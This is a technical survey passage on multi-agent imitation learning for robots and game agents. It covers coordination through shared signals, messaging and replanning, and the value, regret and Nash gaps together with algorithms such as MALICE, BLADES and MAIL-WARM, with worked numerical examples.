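The copula records how the agents' choices depend on each other, but every agent needs the same draw from it. Wang and colleagues suggest giving separate agents the same sequence of random seeds in advance.

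### Shared signals and fixed rules

A shared random signal can coordinate agents without any exchange of messages. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) has a two-agent example in which the best independent policy loses *R*/2 per step on average. A shared coin that selects "both A" or "both B" does better, and its advantage increases without limit as *R* grows. *Signal Instructed Coordination in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) sends agents a common signal and adds a training term that ties their behaviour to it. In *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency* (2023), the agents draw a long string of random bits before the game and read from it as they play.

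Lee and colleagues calculate that if the demonstrations mix *K* modes, and the agents act independently within each mode, a shared signal of log₂ *K* bits, rounded up, is enough to reproduce the mixture exactly. In their test case, two agents must choose opposite actions, and with one shared bit they succeed every time.

Without a signal, better training can raise the success rate in the same case to at most 50%. Lee and colleagues train a central teacher on the joint actions, then train separate policies to copy it, though their full method also uses rewards. If a fraction *m* of the teacher's actions fall between the two modes, independent copies succeed with probability (1 − *m*)²/2, which is 32% when *m* = 20% and 50% when the teacher is perfect.

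The robots need only one bit per encounter, but they must all keep the same place in the sequence. A robot that skips a bit reads the wrong one at every later encounter, so it agrees with the others only half the time. Visitors and pedestrians have no copy of the sequence.

A fixed rule, such as "keep right" or "the lower-numbered robot goes first", doesn't need a random sequence. Such a rule can prevent collisions but still leave traffic flowing poorly. Vyaltsev and colleagues used a priority rule, PIBT, in simulated mazes with 1,048,576 robots. When each robot preferred its shortest path and PIBT settled conflicts, about 11% of the robots were not at their goals when time ran out. When a learned policy proposed the moves and PIBT settled conflicts, every robot arrived.

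A rule like "keep right" also discards the other modes, even when something blocks the right-hand side. Still, an operator who controls every robot would probably do better with a fixed rule or a shared seed than with learned agreement, because either is much easier to check.

### Settling it by message

Robots that can exchange messages can also agree on an option just before acting. In Vyaltsev and colleagues' method, each robot starts with a random intention and sends it to its neighbours. It then samples a vote for an action based on its neighbours' intentions, shifts its own intention part of the way towards that vote, and sends the updated intention. After several rounds, it takes the action its intention favours.

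The researchers trained this method with four rounds on the same two passage demonstrations. It produced workable pairs in 94.8% of samples with four rounds, 99.6% with eight and 99.9% with twelve. If the robots tossed coins each round until they matched, the figures would be 93.8%, 99.6% and 99.98%. The method works differently, so the close fit may be a coincidence, but the comparison illustrates how quickly repeated adjustment can work.

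The result depended on replacing each vote with the demonstrated action 80% of the time during training, so that the messages were usually useful. When the researchers gradually reduced that share to zero, the trained robots agreed only about half the time, probably because early messages are close to noise and the robots never learn to use them.

### Watching the partner and replanning

Every remedy so far needs a communication channel or something arranged in advance. Robots that watch each other and keep revising their plans need neither, so this approach has some chance of working with a stranger. MIMIC-D, from Dong and colleagues, is the clearest example. It trains as follows:

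1. Take a batch of one agent's recorded action sequences, with the observations that go with them. The observations include the positions of the other agents.
2. Add random noise to each sequence, a little in some cases and a lot in others.
3. Have that agent's network estimate the original sequence from the noisy one, the noise level and the observation, and measure the squared error.
4. Repeat for every agent, add up the errors, and update all the networks in one step.

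Each deployed robot runs its own network, which starts from pure noise and removes the noise in stages until it has a plan. The robot carries out only the first part of the plan, then observes again and makes a new one. In the simulated lifting task, robots planned 25 steps at a time and carried out the first 10.

The policy settles on one mode rather than averaging them, even though it is trained with squared error. Suppose the correct swerve is +1 or −1, equally often, and the network receives a noisy version *x*, where the noise has standard deviation σ. The best estimate of the original swerve is tanh(*x*/σ²). If *x* is 0.5 and σ is 2, the estimate is 0.12, which barely favours the right. If σ is 0.5 instead, the estimate is 0.96. The early, noisier stages therefore leave the choice open, and the later ones commit to whichever side the sample has drifted towards. But each robot starts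 from its own noise, so two robots in a symmetrical position can still commit to different sides.

### What the summed loss can teach

Dong and colleagues say that sharing one loss encourages the agents to coordinate, because each update reflects the performance of the whole system. The algebra doesn't support this. With two agents, the total loss is

*L*(θ₁, θ₂) = *L*₁(θ₁) + *L*₂(θ₂),

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of their separate networks. Changing θ₁ has no effect on *L*₂, so the derivative of the total with respect to θ₁ is just the derivative of *L*₁. Agent 1's network gets the same update as it would if it trained alone on the same batch. The optimiser, AdamW, doesn't link the networks either, because it scales each parameter's update using that parameter's own past gradients. Wang and colleagues make the same point about behavioural cloning: maximising the likelihood of a product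 policy amounts to *N* separate cloning tasks.

A summed loss could matter if the networks shared layers or if the developer capped the size of the combined gradient, but the published algorithm does neither. It also draws each agent's batch separately, so the networks may learn from different encounters in the same update.

The experiments support this. One of Dong and colleagues' baselines is a diffusion method with the same summed loss as MIMIC-D, but its agents can't observe each other. In the position-swapping task, its agents collided in 52 of 100 runs, compared with 15 for MIMIC-D. The summed loss can't explain this difference, since both methods use it.

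Observing the partner can make separate policies choose the same option. Once the other robot has moved slightly to its right, the demonstrations that look like the current situation are mostly ones in which both robots went right, so a policy that imitates them accurately will usually go right too. The robot also has to replan, because a plan made entirely at the start could not use this information. Dong and colleagues didn't test agents that observe each other but plan only once, so their experiments don't show how much replanning contributes on its own.

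### Swapping places, crossing and lifting

In the swap task, the demonstrations are spread evenly over the six ways of getting round the obstacle. The table shows how many of 100 runs included each type of collision.

| Method | With the other agent | With the obstacle | Any collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning with a simple network | 18 | 98 | 98 |
| Adversarial imitation | 97 | 99 | 99 |
| Diffusion, other agent hidden | 52 | 1 | 52 |
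| MIMIC-D | 12 | 3 | 15 |

The cloned agents rarely hit each other, but only because they averaged the modes and drove through the obstacle. Both diffusion methods kept the modes separate and almost always avoided the obstacle.

Dong and colleagues also measured how closely each agent's paths resembled the experts' paths, where 0 is a perfect match. MIMIC-D scored 1.50 and 1.24 for the two agents, and diffusion with the other agent hidden scored 1.20 and 1.74. The totals are almost the same, but one method had more than three times as many collisions, so a developer who checked each agent's paths separately could not have told which team was safer.

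In the second task, three agents cross a shared space to reach separate goals. The demonstrators always stayed at least 0.75 units apart. The table gives the number of runs out of 100 in which two agents came closer than each threshold.

| Method | About 0.75 | 0.675 | 0.5625 | 0.375 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning with a simple network | 99 | 94 | 81 | 55 |
| Adversarial imitation | 95 | 92 | 68 | 32 |
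| Diffusion, other agents hidden | 96 | 93 | 85 | 61 |
| MIMIC-D | 95 | 14 | 1 | 0 |

When the threshold is the distance the demonstrators kept, the methods look equally bad. MIMIC-D's agents nearly always came slightly closer than that, but almost never much closer. Whether that is acceptable depends on the robots' real size and stopping distance. The swap task also allowed 10%, using a threshold of 2.7 units when the demonstrators had kept 3 apart, so its count of 15 might have been quite different with a stricter threshold.

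The lifting task is harder because two arms must pick up a pot together and carry it around the same side of an obstacle. In 20 simulated runs, MIMIC-D lifted the pot 18 times and finished the task 15 times. Diffusion with the other arm hidden lifted it 5 times and cloning lifted it twice, but neither finished the task.

With two real arms and a basket, MIMIC-D succeeded in 19 of 20 trials after eight demonstrations for each side. The real task was easier than the simulated one in some respects. The basket always started in the same place and could bend a little, whereas small oscillations could make the simulated arms drop the rigid pot. Twenty trials leave considerable uncertainty about the true success rate.

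The real arms sometimes started in opposite directions, wavered, and settled on one side after replanning. The basket may have helped, because an arm that pulls one way also moves its partner's gripper slightly. Two robots approaching each other in a corridor have no such physical link. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that in highly symmetrical settings their agents may choose incompatible modes and then collide or stall while trying to avoid each other.

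### How long agreement takes

A simple model shows how much time replanning needs. Two robots each pick left or right at random. If they match, they keep the choice. If they don't, both draw again. Each draw matches with probability ½, so the chance that they still disagree after *k* draws is 2⁻ᵏ:

| Draws | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still disagree | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 6.3% | 3.1% | 0.1% |

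The number of draws depends on the time before contact. Suppose the robots start 6 metres apart, each moves towards the other at 1 metre per second, and stepping aside takes 1 second. They would meet after 3 seconds, so the last useful draw comes at 2 seconds. If they draw at the start and every half second after that, they get five draws and fail to agree in 3.1% of encounters. If each moved at 2 metres per second, they would meet after 1.5 seconds and get only two draws, so they would fail in 25% of encounters, eight times as often.

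A failure rate of 3.1% is too high for a busy building, where 1,000 such encounters would leave about 31 pairs without an agreement. The robots need 20 draws to bring the rate below one in a million. At the slower speed, that means noticing each other from 21 metres away. Robots that can stop have the safer option of halting and continuing to draw.

Larger groups take longer. If three robots all redraw until they match, they still disagree after five draws in 24% of cases.

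The model assumes that a match lasts, but with learned policies this depends on the data. For both robots to keep right after stepping right, the demonstrations need to show people doing the same. If the policy is still equally likely to choose either side, the next draw can undo the match.

The model also assumes that robots redraw at random after a clash. A policy that follows its partner may do worse, as when two people keep stepping aside in the same direction. Suppose one robot has chosen right and the other left, and each switches to the other's choice with probability *q*. They match only if exactly one switches, which has probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). That is at most ½, when *q* = ½. If each switches 90% of the time, it is only 18%, and after five draws they still disagree in 23% of encounters.

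A small difference in timing can lead two robots to choose the same option. If one replans just after the other has visibly moved, it can immediately follow that move. Developers could therefore have robots replan at slightly different, random times, although very similar robots might still act before either has seen the other move.

### Training against an old partner

Agents can also settle on one option during training, but a fixed dataset makes this hard because the recorded partners never adapt. *Coordination Failure in Cooperative Offline MARL* (Tilbury, Formanek and colleagues, 2024) showed that coordination can fail badly in offline reinforcement learning, which uses rewards to improve on the recorded behaviour. Plain cloning avoids this particular failure because it copies each agent's recorded action instead of looking for a better one.

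In their simplest game, two agents each choose a number, and both receive the product, *R* = *x* × *y*. The reward is positive when the numbers have the same sign. Suppose the agents' current choices are *x* = 0.2 and *y* = 0.2, and the next recorded example is *x* = 0.5 and *y* = −0.5. Agent 1 lowers *x* because its partner's recorded number is negative, and agent 2 raises *y* because its partner's is positive. With a step size of 1, *x* becomes −0.3 and *y* becomes 0.7. The reward falls from 0.04 to −0.21, even though each agent improved its reply to the recorded partner.

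More data doesn't necessarily help. Tilbury and colleagues spread recorded actions evenly between −1 and 1, and by chance the averages were −0.02 for *x* and 0.04 for *y*. These small offsets from zero made *x* rise and *y* fall during training, wherever the agents started. In another game, the agents lose more points the further apart their numbers are, and each learns to match its partner's recorded average. If the averages are 0.2 and 0.6, the first agent moves to 0.6 and the second to 0.2, so their numbers still differ.

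A third game has two equally good modes, with both agents choosing 0.61 or both choosing −0.61. If the recorded actions average zero, the partners' positive and negative actions cancel out and both agents learn to choose 0. This is mode averaging again, even though each agent is maximising a reward. Tilbury and colleagues address it by training more often on recordings in which the joint action is close to what the current policies would do.

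CODA, which Hedman, Tessera and colleagues (2026) present in *CODA*, generates new data instead. It also uses rewards. A diffusion model learns to produce whole recordings of the team, including every agent's observations and actions. As training continues, CODA steers the model towards recordings that fit the current policies. It aims for the distribution

*p*(τ) ∝ *p*_data(τ) × ∏ₜ π(*a*ₜ | *o*ₜ)^λ,

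where τ is a recording, π is the current joint policy and λ sets the strength of the steering. In the product game, agents that currently choose 0.2 and 0.2 would mostly train on examples with two positive numbers. Each then responds to a partner like its present one, and both move up. When the policies change, CODA generates new data to match.

CODA found the best joint actions in both the product game and the two-mode game. Diffusion without steering reproduced the original failure. Steering towards high rewards instead of the current policies also failed in the two-mode game, because the data still didn't change as the agents changed.

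Results were less clear in a simulated running robot with two agents controlling its joints. CODA had its strongest results on the two datasets that included expert behaviour, but on the medium and poor datasets it did no better than diffusion without steering. Hedman and colleagues suggest that as the policies improved, they needed examples unlike any in those datasets, while CODA is designed to stay close to the data. CODA also produces agreement only among agents that trained together, so an agent trained separately may have settled on the other mode.

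## When one agent departs from the demonstrated pattern

Agents that have learned to choose compatible options can still fail when one of them stops following its policy. In Tang and colleagues' example, a busy driver ignores a routing app that learned from an older app's recommendations.

### Value gap, regret gap and Nash gap

Suppose first that every driver obeys. Let *J*ᵢ(E) be agent *i*'s expected total reward when everyone follows the expert, here the old app, and let *J*ᵢ(L) be the same quantity for the learned policy. The value gap is the loss of whichever agent does worst out of the change:

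maxᵢ [*J*ᵢ(E) − *J*ᵢ(L)].

Now suppose that one driver disobeys. A deviation φ is a rule that gives the action agent *i* actually takes for each state and recommendation. *J*ᵢ(L, φ) is agent *i*'s reward when it follows φ and the others follow the learned policy. The regret of the learned policy is the most that any agent can gain by deviating:

Regret(L) = max over *i* and φ of [*J*ᵢ(L, φ) − *J*ᵢ(L)].

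The regret gap is the learner's regret minus the expert's, Regret(L) − Regret(E). If the expert is at an equilibrium, Regret(E) is zero, so the gap equals the learner's regret. The Nash gap is the analogous measure for product policies, where no mediator recommends actions. It is the most any one agent can gain by switching to its best reply while the others keep their learned policies.

Tang and colleagues split an agent's gain from deviating into three terms:

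*J*ᵢ(L, φ) − *J*ᵢ(L) = [*J*ᵢ(L, φ) − *J*ᵢ(E, φ)] + [*J*ᵢ(E, φ) − *J*ᵢ(E)] + [*J*ᵢ(E) − *J*ᵢ(L)].

In an invented example, our driver turns into a side street, and the old app reacts by sending other cars down the same street. The new app has no example of this situation and sends no other cars there.

| | Driver obeys | Driver takes the side street |
|---|---|---|
| Old app | 30 minutes | 34 minutes |
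| New app | 30 minutes | 24 minutes |

If each minute saved counts as a reward of 1, the three terms are 34 − 24 = 10, 30 − 34 = −4 and 30 − 30 = 0. The driver gains 6 minutes by ignoring the new app, but would have lost 4 by ignoring the old one.

The last term is the ordinary value gap for this driver, which standard imitation methods can make small. The middle term depends only on the expert. The first term is the problem, because it compares the two apps in traffic that exists only after someone has disobeyed.

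The problem is specific to groups. A single agent's best deviation is to adopt the optimal policy, which earns *J*\* whichever policy the agent had before. The regret gap is then (*J*\* − *J*(L)) − (*J*\* − *J*(E)) = *J*(E) − *J*(L), which is the value gap.

A small regret gap doesn't guarantee good performance either. Suppose two walkers each get 2 if both keep right, 1 if both keep left and 0 if they clash. If the experts keep right and the learners keep left, no walker in either pair gains by switching alone, so the regret gap is zero. But each learner earns 1 less than the experts. Tang and colleagues prove that if the regret gap is zero for every possible reward and deviation, the value gap is also zero. A developer who can test only one reward needs to measure both gaps.

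### A perfect copy with a large regret gap

A policy can match the expert's occupancy measure exactly and still have a regret gap that grows with the length of the task. Tang and colleagues prove this with a game like this one. Two agents play for ten steps and choose A, B or C at each step. Both receive the same reward.

1. At the start, the expert recommends A to both agents. The pair (A, A) leads to a quiet road, where the reward is 0 at every step whatever the agents do.
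2. If agent 1 plays B at the start and agent 2 plays A, they reach a junction instead. All other pairs lead to the quiet road.
3. At the junction, the pair (B, A) leads to a road that pays 1 at each of the remaining eight steps. All other pairs lead back to the quiet road.
4. If the agents ever reached the junction, the expert would recommend (C, C). The learned policy recommends (A, A) there and copies the expert everywhere else.

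When both agents obey, the expert's team and the learned team go from the start to the quiet road and stay there. They take the same actions in the same states equally often, so their occupancy measures are identical and the value gap is zero for any reward.

Neither agent gains by deviating alone from the expert's recommendations, so the expert's regret is 0. Agent 1 can reach the junction by playing B, but agent 2 then plays C, so the pair (B, A) never occurs. Agent 2 can't reach the junction by itself.

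Under the learned policy, agent 2 plays A at the junction. Agent 1 can therefore play B twice, reach the road with rewards and collect 1 at each of steps 3 to 10, a gain of 8. In a game of *H* steps the gain is *H* − 2, or 98 for 100 steps. More demonstrations would not help, because the expert's team never visits the junction.

Since the reward is shared, agent 2 also gains 8, and nobody is worse off. The regret gap measures how much an agent can gain by leaving the pattern, not how much harm this does to others. Suppose instead that the road with the reward gives agent 1 a reward of 1 per step and agent 2 a reward of −1. The expert's policy is still an equilibrium, but under the learned policy, agent 1 can now leave the pattern and reduce agent 2's total reward by 8.

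A learner with a map of the roads could avoid this loss by recommending C to agent 2 at the junction, because C leads back to the familiar quiet road whatever agent 1 does. In *Learning Equilibria from Data*, Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025) construct a game with opposed rewards in which even a complete map is not enough, because each pair of actions at the unvisited state leads to a different place and the recordings don't show how to choose between them. Freihaut and colleagues prove that any method that learns only from fixed recordings fails on some game of this kind, with a Nash gap at least as large as the task's effective length.

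### Two ways to learn what the expert would have done

The learner needs some evidence of what the expert would do after a deviation. Tang and colleagues offer two algorithms, MALICE and BLADES. MALICE needs demonstrations that already include every state, and BLADES needs an expert who can answer questions. Their guarantees use three quantities besides the horizon *H*:

- The imitation error ε measures how far the learned recommendations are from the expert's, on average.
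- The coverage β is the smallest share of time that the expert's team spends in any state.
- The recoverability *u* is the most that one joint action can change any agent's later total, if the others then follow the expert. It is small if a mistake costs a few seconds, and can be as large as the whole task if a mistake causes a crash.

Even plain cloning depends on how well the demonstrations cover the states the group will reach. If the expert's team spends a share β of its time in some state, a policy with average error ε can have an error as large as ε/β in that state. A deviating agent may keep the group there at almost every step, so the average error is no longer a good guide to performance.

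MALICE handles this by changing the weight of each demonstration. In each round it does the following:

1. Run the current policy with one agent following one possible deviation, and count how often each state comes up.
2. Divide each count by how often the state comes up in the demonstrations. A state that fills 1% of the demonstrations and 20% of the new run gets a weight of 20.
3. Repeat for every deviation by every agent, and find the one with the largest weighted imitation error.
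4. Update the policy to reduce these worst-case errors, including those from earlier rounds.

MALICE weights each state by dividing by how often it appears in the demonstrations, so the demonstrations must include every state. BLADES also runs the learned policy with one agent deviating, but it asks the expert for a recommendation in each state the agents reach, then trains on the answers. It extends DAgger, which asks only about states that the learner reaches without such deliberate deviations.

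| Method | Requirement | Regret gap, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| Joint behavioural cloning | Coverage β | ε*uH*/β |
| Joint inverse reinforcement learning | Coverage β | ε*uH*/β |
| MALICE | Some coverage of every state | ε*uH* |
| BLADES | An expert who answers | ε*uH* |

Suppose ε is 1%, *u* is 1 and *H* is 10. The formula for MALICE and BLADES gives 0.1. If the game has 72 states, β is at most 1/72, so the formula for cloning gives at least 7.2. If the team spends only one step in 1,000 in the rarest state, the cloning formula gives 100. With rewards between −1 and 1, the gap can't exceed 20, so a bound of 100 guarantees nothing.

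The comparison unfairly favors MALICE because ε means something different in each row. For cloning, it is the average error in the states the expert visits, while for MALICE it is the error after reweighting, and reducing that error to 1% requires enough examples of the rarest states. MALICE makes the best use of the rare examples in the data, but it can't make up for missing ones.

Inverse reinforcement learning has no advantage over cloning here, although it keeps the value gap to about ε*H*, while cloning's gap can reach ε*H*². A learner practicing in a simulator can see where its own actions lead, but not what the expert would have recommended there.

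Both new algorithms loop over every deviation, which is impractical because an agent with four actions in a 72-state game has 4²⁸⁸ (about 10¹⁷³) of them. Tang and colleagues leave practical versions to future work.

### How much a low error guarantees

Bergerault and colleagues ask when a developer can infer a small Nash gap from a small imitation error alone. They use a discount factor γ, so a reward *t* steps ahead counts γᵗ as much as one now. The task's effective length is 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. With rewards between −1 and 1, the Nash gap can't exceed 2/(1 − γ).

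Their positive result for perfect imitation has a short proof. The occupancy measure of a state and action is the share of time spent in the state multiplied by the probability of the action there:

ρ(*s*, *a*) = μ(*s*) π(*a* | *s*).

If the expert visits every state, μ(*s*) is never zero, and dividing ρ by μ recovers π(*a* | *s*) everywhere. A learner that matches ρ exactly must then have the expert's policy, and its Nash gap is zero.

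Matching how often the experts visit each state is not enough, even when they visit all of them. In Bergerault and colleagues' example, two agents move among three states. The experts always choose the same action as each other and earn 2/3 per step on average. The learned agents always choose different actions and earn −1 per step, yet both pairs spend a third of their time in each state. An agent that switches to match its partner gains at least 5/3 per step, or 16.7 out of a possible 20 when γ = 0.9. Measures based only on where agents go, such as Wen and colleagues' scores for imitated football teams, could miss an error like this.

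Real learners never match the expert exactly. Bergerault and colleagues prove a guarantee for imperfect cloning if each expert's policy is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is the agent's best choice whatever the others do. For *n* agents, the Nash gap is then at most

2*n*ε/(1 − γ)².

Ignoring the factor of 2, two agents with an error of 1% get the following:

| γ | Effective length | Guaranteed Nash gap | Largest possible gap |
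|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 200 | 200 |

An error rate that gives a useful guarantee over ten steps therefore gives none over a hundred. Guaranteeing a gap of 2 in the longer task would require an error rate of 0.01%.

Dominance is also a strange assumption for coordination. In the corridor, neither side is dominant, because the best side depends on which side the other walker takes. The walkers wouldn't need a convention if one side were dominant.

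A more general bound covers some of these cases by replacing 2*n*ε with 2*n*ε + δ(ε). Here δ(ε) is the furthest that an agent's best reply can move when the other agents' policies change by ε, with both changes averaged over the states that the experts visit. In a single corridor encounter, a walker whose partner keeps right 99% of the time should still keep right, so δ is zero for small errors and a firm convention like this one can survive imperfect copying.

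But δ can also jump to its maximum for arbitrarily small errors. Bergerault and colleagues give an example where the experts reach one state so rarely that a completely wrong action there barely changes the average error. The wrong action makes it worthwhile for the other agent to go to that state, so its best reply changes completely. Estimating δ for a real task requires some knowledge of the rewards, which imitation learners usually don't have.

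*Population-Aware Imitation Learning in Mean-field Games with Common Noise* (Lambrecht and Laurière, 2026) studies populations so large that one agent's choice has no effect on the crowd as a whole, so a single deviation can't push everyone else into an unfamiliar situation. Under smoothness assumptions, the gain from deviating shrinks to zero as the imitation error does. The bound for cloning still grows exponentially with the number of steps (if each step doubles it, it grows by a factor of 1,024 over ten steps), whereas the bound for matching occupancy measures grows only polynomially. Two robots in a corridor are very far from this setting, because each is half of the traffic.

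### How many questions the expert must answer

BLADES shows that an expert who answers questions can replace coverage, but Tang and colleagues' analysis doesn't say how many questions are needed. Freihaut and colleagues gave the first counts, for two players with opposed rewards. From here on, ε is the Nash gap the developer will accept.

They first weaken the coverage requirement so that the recordings need to include only the states a player would reach by making its best reply to the other's policy, rather than every state. If these states appear often enough, plain cloning needs on the order of ε⁻² demonstrations. If they don't, two algorithms query the expert instead.

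MAIL-BRO assumes access to a best-response oracle, a program that returns the best reply to any policy. The algorithm plays the current policy against that reply, queries the expert for its actions in the states they reach, and adjusts the policy. This is a strong assumption because computing the best reply normally requires knowing the rewards. MURMAIL removes the oracle by training an opponent to reach the states where the learned policy differs most from the expert's. It also queries the expert throughout that training, so it needs many more queries than MAIL-BRO.

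| Algorithm | Needs an oracle | Questions grow as | Increase when ε is halved | Questions at ε = 0.1 | Time at 10 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MURMAIL | No | ε⁻⁸ | 256 times | 100 million | 32 years |
| MAIL-BRO | Yes | ε⁻⁴ | 16 times | 10,000 | 28 hours |
| MAIL-WARM | No | ε⁻² | 4 times | 100 | 17 minutes |

The last two columns leave out every factor except ε, so they show only how the methods compare.

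The third algorithm, MAIL-WARM, comes from a follow-up by Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*. It separates exploration from imitation:

1. Have the expert play as player 2.
2. For each state and each time step, train player 1 to reach that state at that time, ignoring the game's real rewards.
3. Let player 1 use a random mixture of these exploring policies, and record how the expert responds as player 2.
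4. Swap the roles and repeat.
5. Clone each player from the recordings in which the other one explored.

The researchers prove that no method can improve on ε⁻², so later work can reduce only the other factors, which are still enormous. The full formula is *H*⁷*S*³*A*³/ε² for *H* steps, *S* states and *A* actions. With ten steps, 72 states, four actions and ε = 0.1, it gives about 2 × 10¹⁶ questions. This is an upper bound for the hardest games, and the experiments must have used far fewer.

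*Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* also explains why recordings of skilled players are a poor guide to deviations. Skilled players don't make bad moves, so the recordings don't show how to punish those moves. In the paper's three-state game, player 2 can stay on a safe path or enter a contest that player 1 wins on average if both play well. Expert opponents never enter the contest, so the recordings don't show how player 1 should play it. A learned player 1 may play it predictably, and player 2 can then profit from entering, which would have lost against the expert. The proven loss is modest in a short game, at least 0.15 over ten steps, but it grows with the length of the game, and no amount of recorded expert play removes it.

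The experiments used a race between two agents on a 3 × 3 grid, which has 72 states because the agents can't share a square. With cloning, the Nash gap stayed roughly constant however much data was used. Recordings from a mixture of equilibria, which visited more states, lowered the gap but didn't close it. MURMAIL and MAIL-WARM both reduced the gap as they made more queries, and MAIL-WARM needed far fewer.

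### Carrying answers over to similar states

These algorithms treat every state as unrelated to every other, which is impossible for a robot with a camera. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (Viano, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) describes each state by *d* features, such as the distance between the agents. The learner can then apply what it learns in one state to states with similar features. Coverage depends on whether the recordings include the relevant features, and the number of questions for the expert grows as *H*⁷*d*⁴/ε², regardless of the number of states.

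Good features can even make questions unnecessary. On the same grid, cloning still failed with a separate feature for each state and action, and with 80 features based on the agents' relative positions. With features from a linear neural network, cloning's Nash gap fell to zero. Viano and colleagues point out that such features are difficult to find, so a developer can't rely on having them. Similar-looking states can also need opposite actions. For example, an agent that should keep right in an empty corridor should keep left in one with lockers along the right-hand wall.

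They also built a version with deep neural networks and tested it on Connect4, where the first player can always force a win. Each learner played first. The opponents were a program trained to exploit it and five versions of an optimal solver with increasing amounts of noise.

| Opponent | Cloning, share of games won | With questions to the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to exploit the learner | 0% | 21% |
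| Solver, least noise | 0% | 32% |
| Solver, noise level 2 | 5% | 60% |
| Solver, noise level 3 | 21% | 81% |
| Solver, noise level 4 | 40% | 92% |
| Solver, most noise | 54% | 97% |

Asking the expert helped against every opponent, especially those that made some mistakes. The resulting player still failed to win in 79% of its games against an opponent trained to exploit it, even though they started from a position where perfect play always wins. The expert was an optimal solver, which instantly gives a correct move for any position, however many times it is queried.

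### Asking a human team

In the theory, a query takes a state and returns an action drawn from the expert's policy for that state. But a team of people may have no policy for a situation that none of them has met. If no convention covers it, their answers will be guesses, and the learner will copy the guesses as if they were expertise.

The way a developer asks also affects the answer. If people each see a paused replay and answer "what would you do?" separately, their answers may clash even if the same people would have avoided each other in a real corridor. Asking a coach for the whole team's actions avoids the clash, but the coach's plan may differ from what the players would do. The most faithful method is to put the team in the situation and let it play on. This is slow, and for a near-collision between cars it is acceptable only in a simulator.

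Even a single person finds it hard to say which action to take at an isolated moment. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane et al., 2018) explains that DAgger asks people for actions while they aren't fully in control of the vehicle. This can reduce safety, and it probably makes the answers worse because the vehicle doesn't respond as the person expects. In HG-DAgger, the person watches the learned policy drive and takes over when necessary. This method did better than both DAgger and behavioral cloning in simulated and real driving tasks.

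*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) applies this approach to many robots that share one policy for a task. Human operators take over when a robot needs correcting, and the policy trains only on action sequences that came entirely from a person. This excludes the moments around the handover, when operators hesitate or make abrupt adjustments. Each takeover shows how to correct one robot but gives little information about what its teammates should do meanwhile.

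*Robots that Collaborate* (2026) comes closer to querying a team. It trains robot A first, then freezes A's policy and has an operator control robot B while A runs. The developers vary A's speed and timing, add noise to its actions and move objects from their usual starting positions. The operator has to wait, give way, recover and resume, and B learns from these responses. This method resembles MAIL-WARM, in which one player explores while the expert controls the other, but it uses a short list of plausible variations instead of searching through every state. Like *R2BC*, the method needs only one operator.

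The proofs also assume that the expert, here the operator, keeps the same policy however often the learner asks. A person who works for hours with an erratic partner will probably become more cautious, so their answers at the end of the day will come from a different policy than those at the start.

### Teams with no strategic members

A developer of warehouse robots could object that none of this applies to their robots, which all belong to one owner, have no interests of their own, and so won't abandon the plan for private gain. Tang and colleagues agree that the value gap can be a reasonable objective when agents aren't strategic.

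A robot can also leave the pattern without a motive. Its wheel may jam, someone may push it, or the operator may replace it with a newer model that turns more slowly. Any of these can put the rest of the team in a state that the demonstrations don't include. In *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2025) treat malfunctions as a neglected risk in cooperative teams. During training, one component of their system chooses which agent fails and when, concentrating on the moments that matter most for performance. Another makes the faulty agent act either randomly or as harmfully as possible. This training made teams more robust in four kinds of simulated task.

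Accidental departures usually do less harm than strategic ones. In the ten-step game with opposed rewards, agent 1 has to play B twice in a row to reach the road where agent 2 loses a total of 8. A faulty agent 1 that picks among its three actions at random plays B twice in a row with probability 1/9, so agent 2 loses about 0.9 on average.

Simply training with teams of different sizes may be enough to handle faults like this. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes* (2026) trained data-collecting drones this way in simulation. The teams kept up their performance when drones failed at random partway through a task, because they had already trained at the smaller size. These drones learned from a known reward, though, and an imitation learner has no such reward from which to learn how a smaller team should divide the work.

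For a team with a common goal, the regret gap is also the wrong measure. A robot with a jammed wheel gains nothing from its fault, and the owner needs to know how much worse the learned team copes with the fault than the expert team would have. That difference is the first term of the decomposition with its sign reversed. Tang and colleagues' proof bounds this term in both directions and for every agent's reward, so a low error in BLADES also limits the extra damage from any deviation included in its training.

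This suggests a practical version of BLADES for cooperative teams. The theory allows any set of deviations, so the developer can list likely faults instead of searching 10¹⁷³ possibilities. With three robots and four faults, such as stopping, moving at half speed, reacting late and drifting off course, each round takes 12 runs. An operator then shows the healthy robots what to do in the states those runs reach. The guarantee covers only the listed faults and compares the robots with the operator, who may also handle a fault badly.

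A newcomer is harder to put on such a list. A visitor who always keeps left departs from the team's pattern at every encounter because they are following a different convention.

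## Learning conventions well enough to work with people

A robot that joins a group of people has to find the convention they already use, even if another one would work just as well or better.

Self-play, in which a program trains with copies of itself, has produced programs that beat champions at Go, but the same method can fail when the task requires teamwork. In a two-player game with exactly opposed rewards, an equilibrium strategy guarantees the same minimum result against any opponent, and an opponent's mistakes only help. In a shared task, however, a partner's surprising move hurts both players. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from the card game Hanabi. Agents that trained together came to use the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, which no human partner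 would immediately understand.

### Using a little data to choose the equilibrium

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, proposed adding a few observations of the real group to self-play. Each simulated agent *i* maximises

*J*ᵢ(π) + λ Σ log πᵢ(*a* | *s*),

where *J*ᵢ is its expected total reward in self-play and the sum runs over the recorded actions. The second term is ordinary behavioural cloning, and λ sets its weight. In traffic, the reward teaches the agent how to drive and the recordings tell it which side to drive on.

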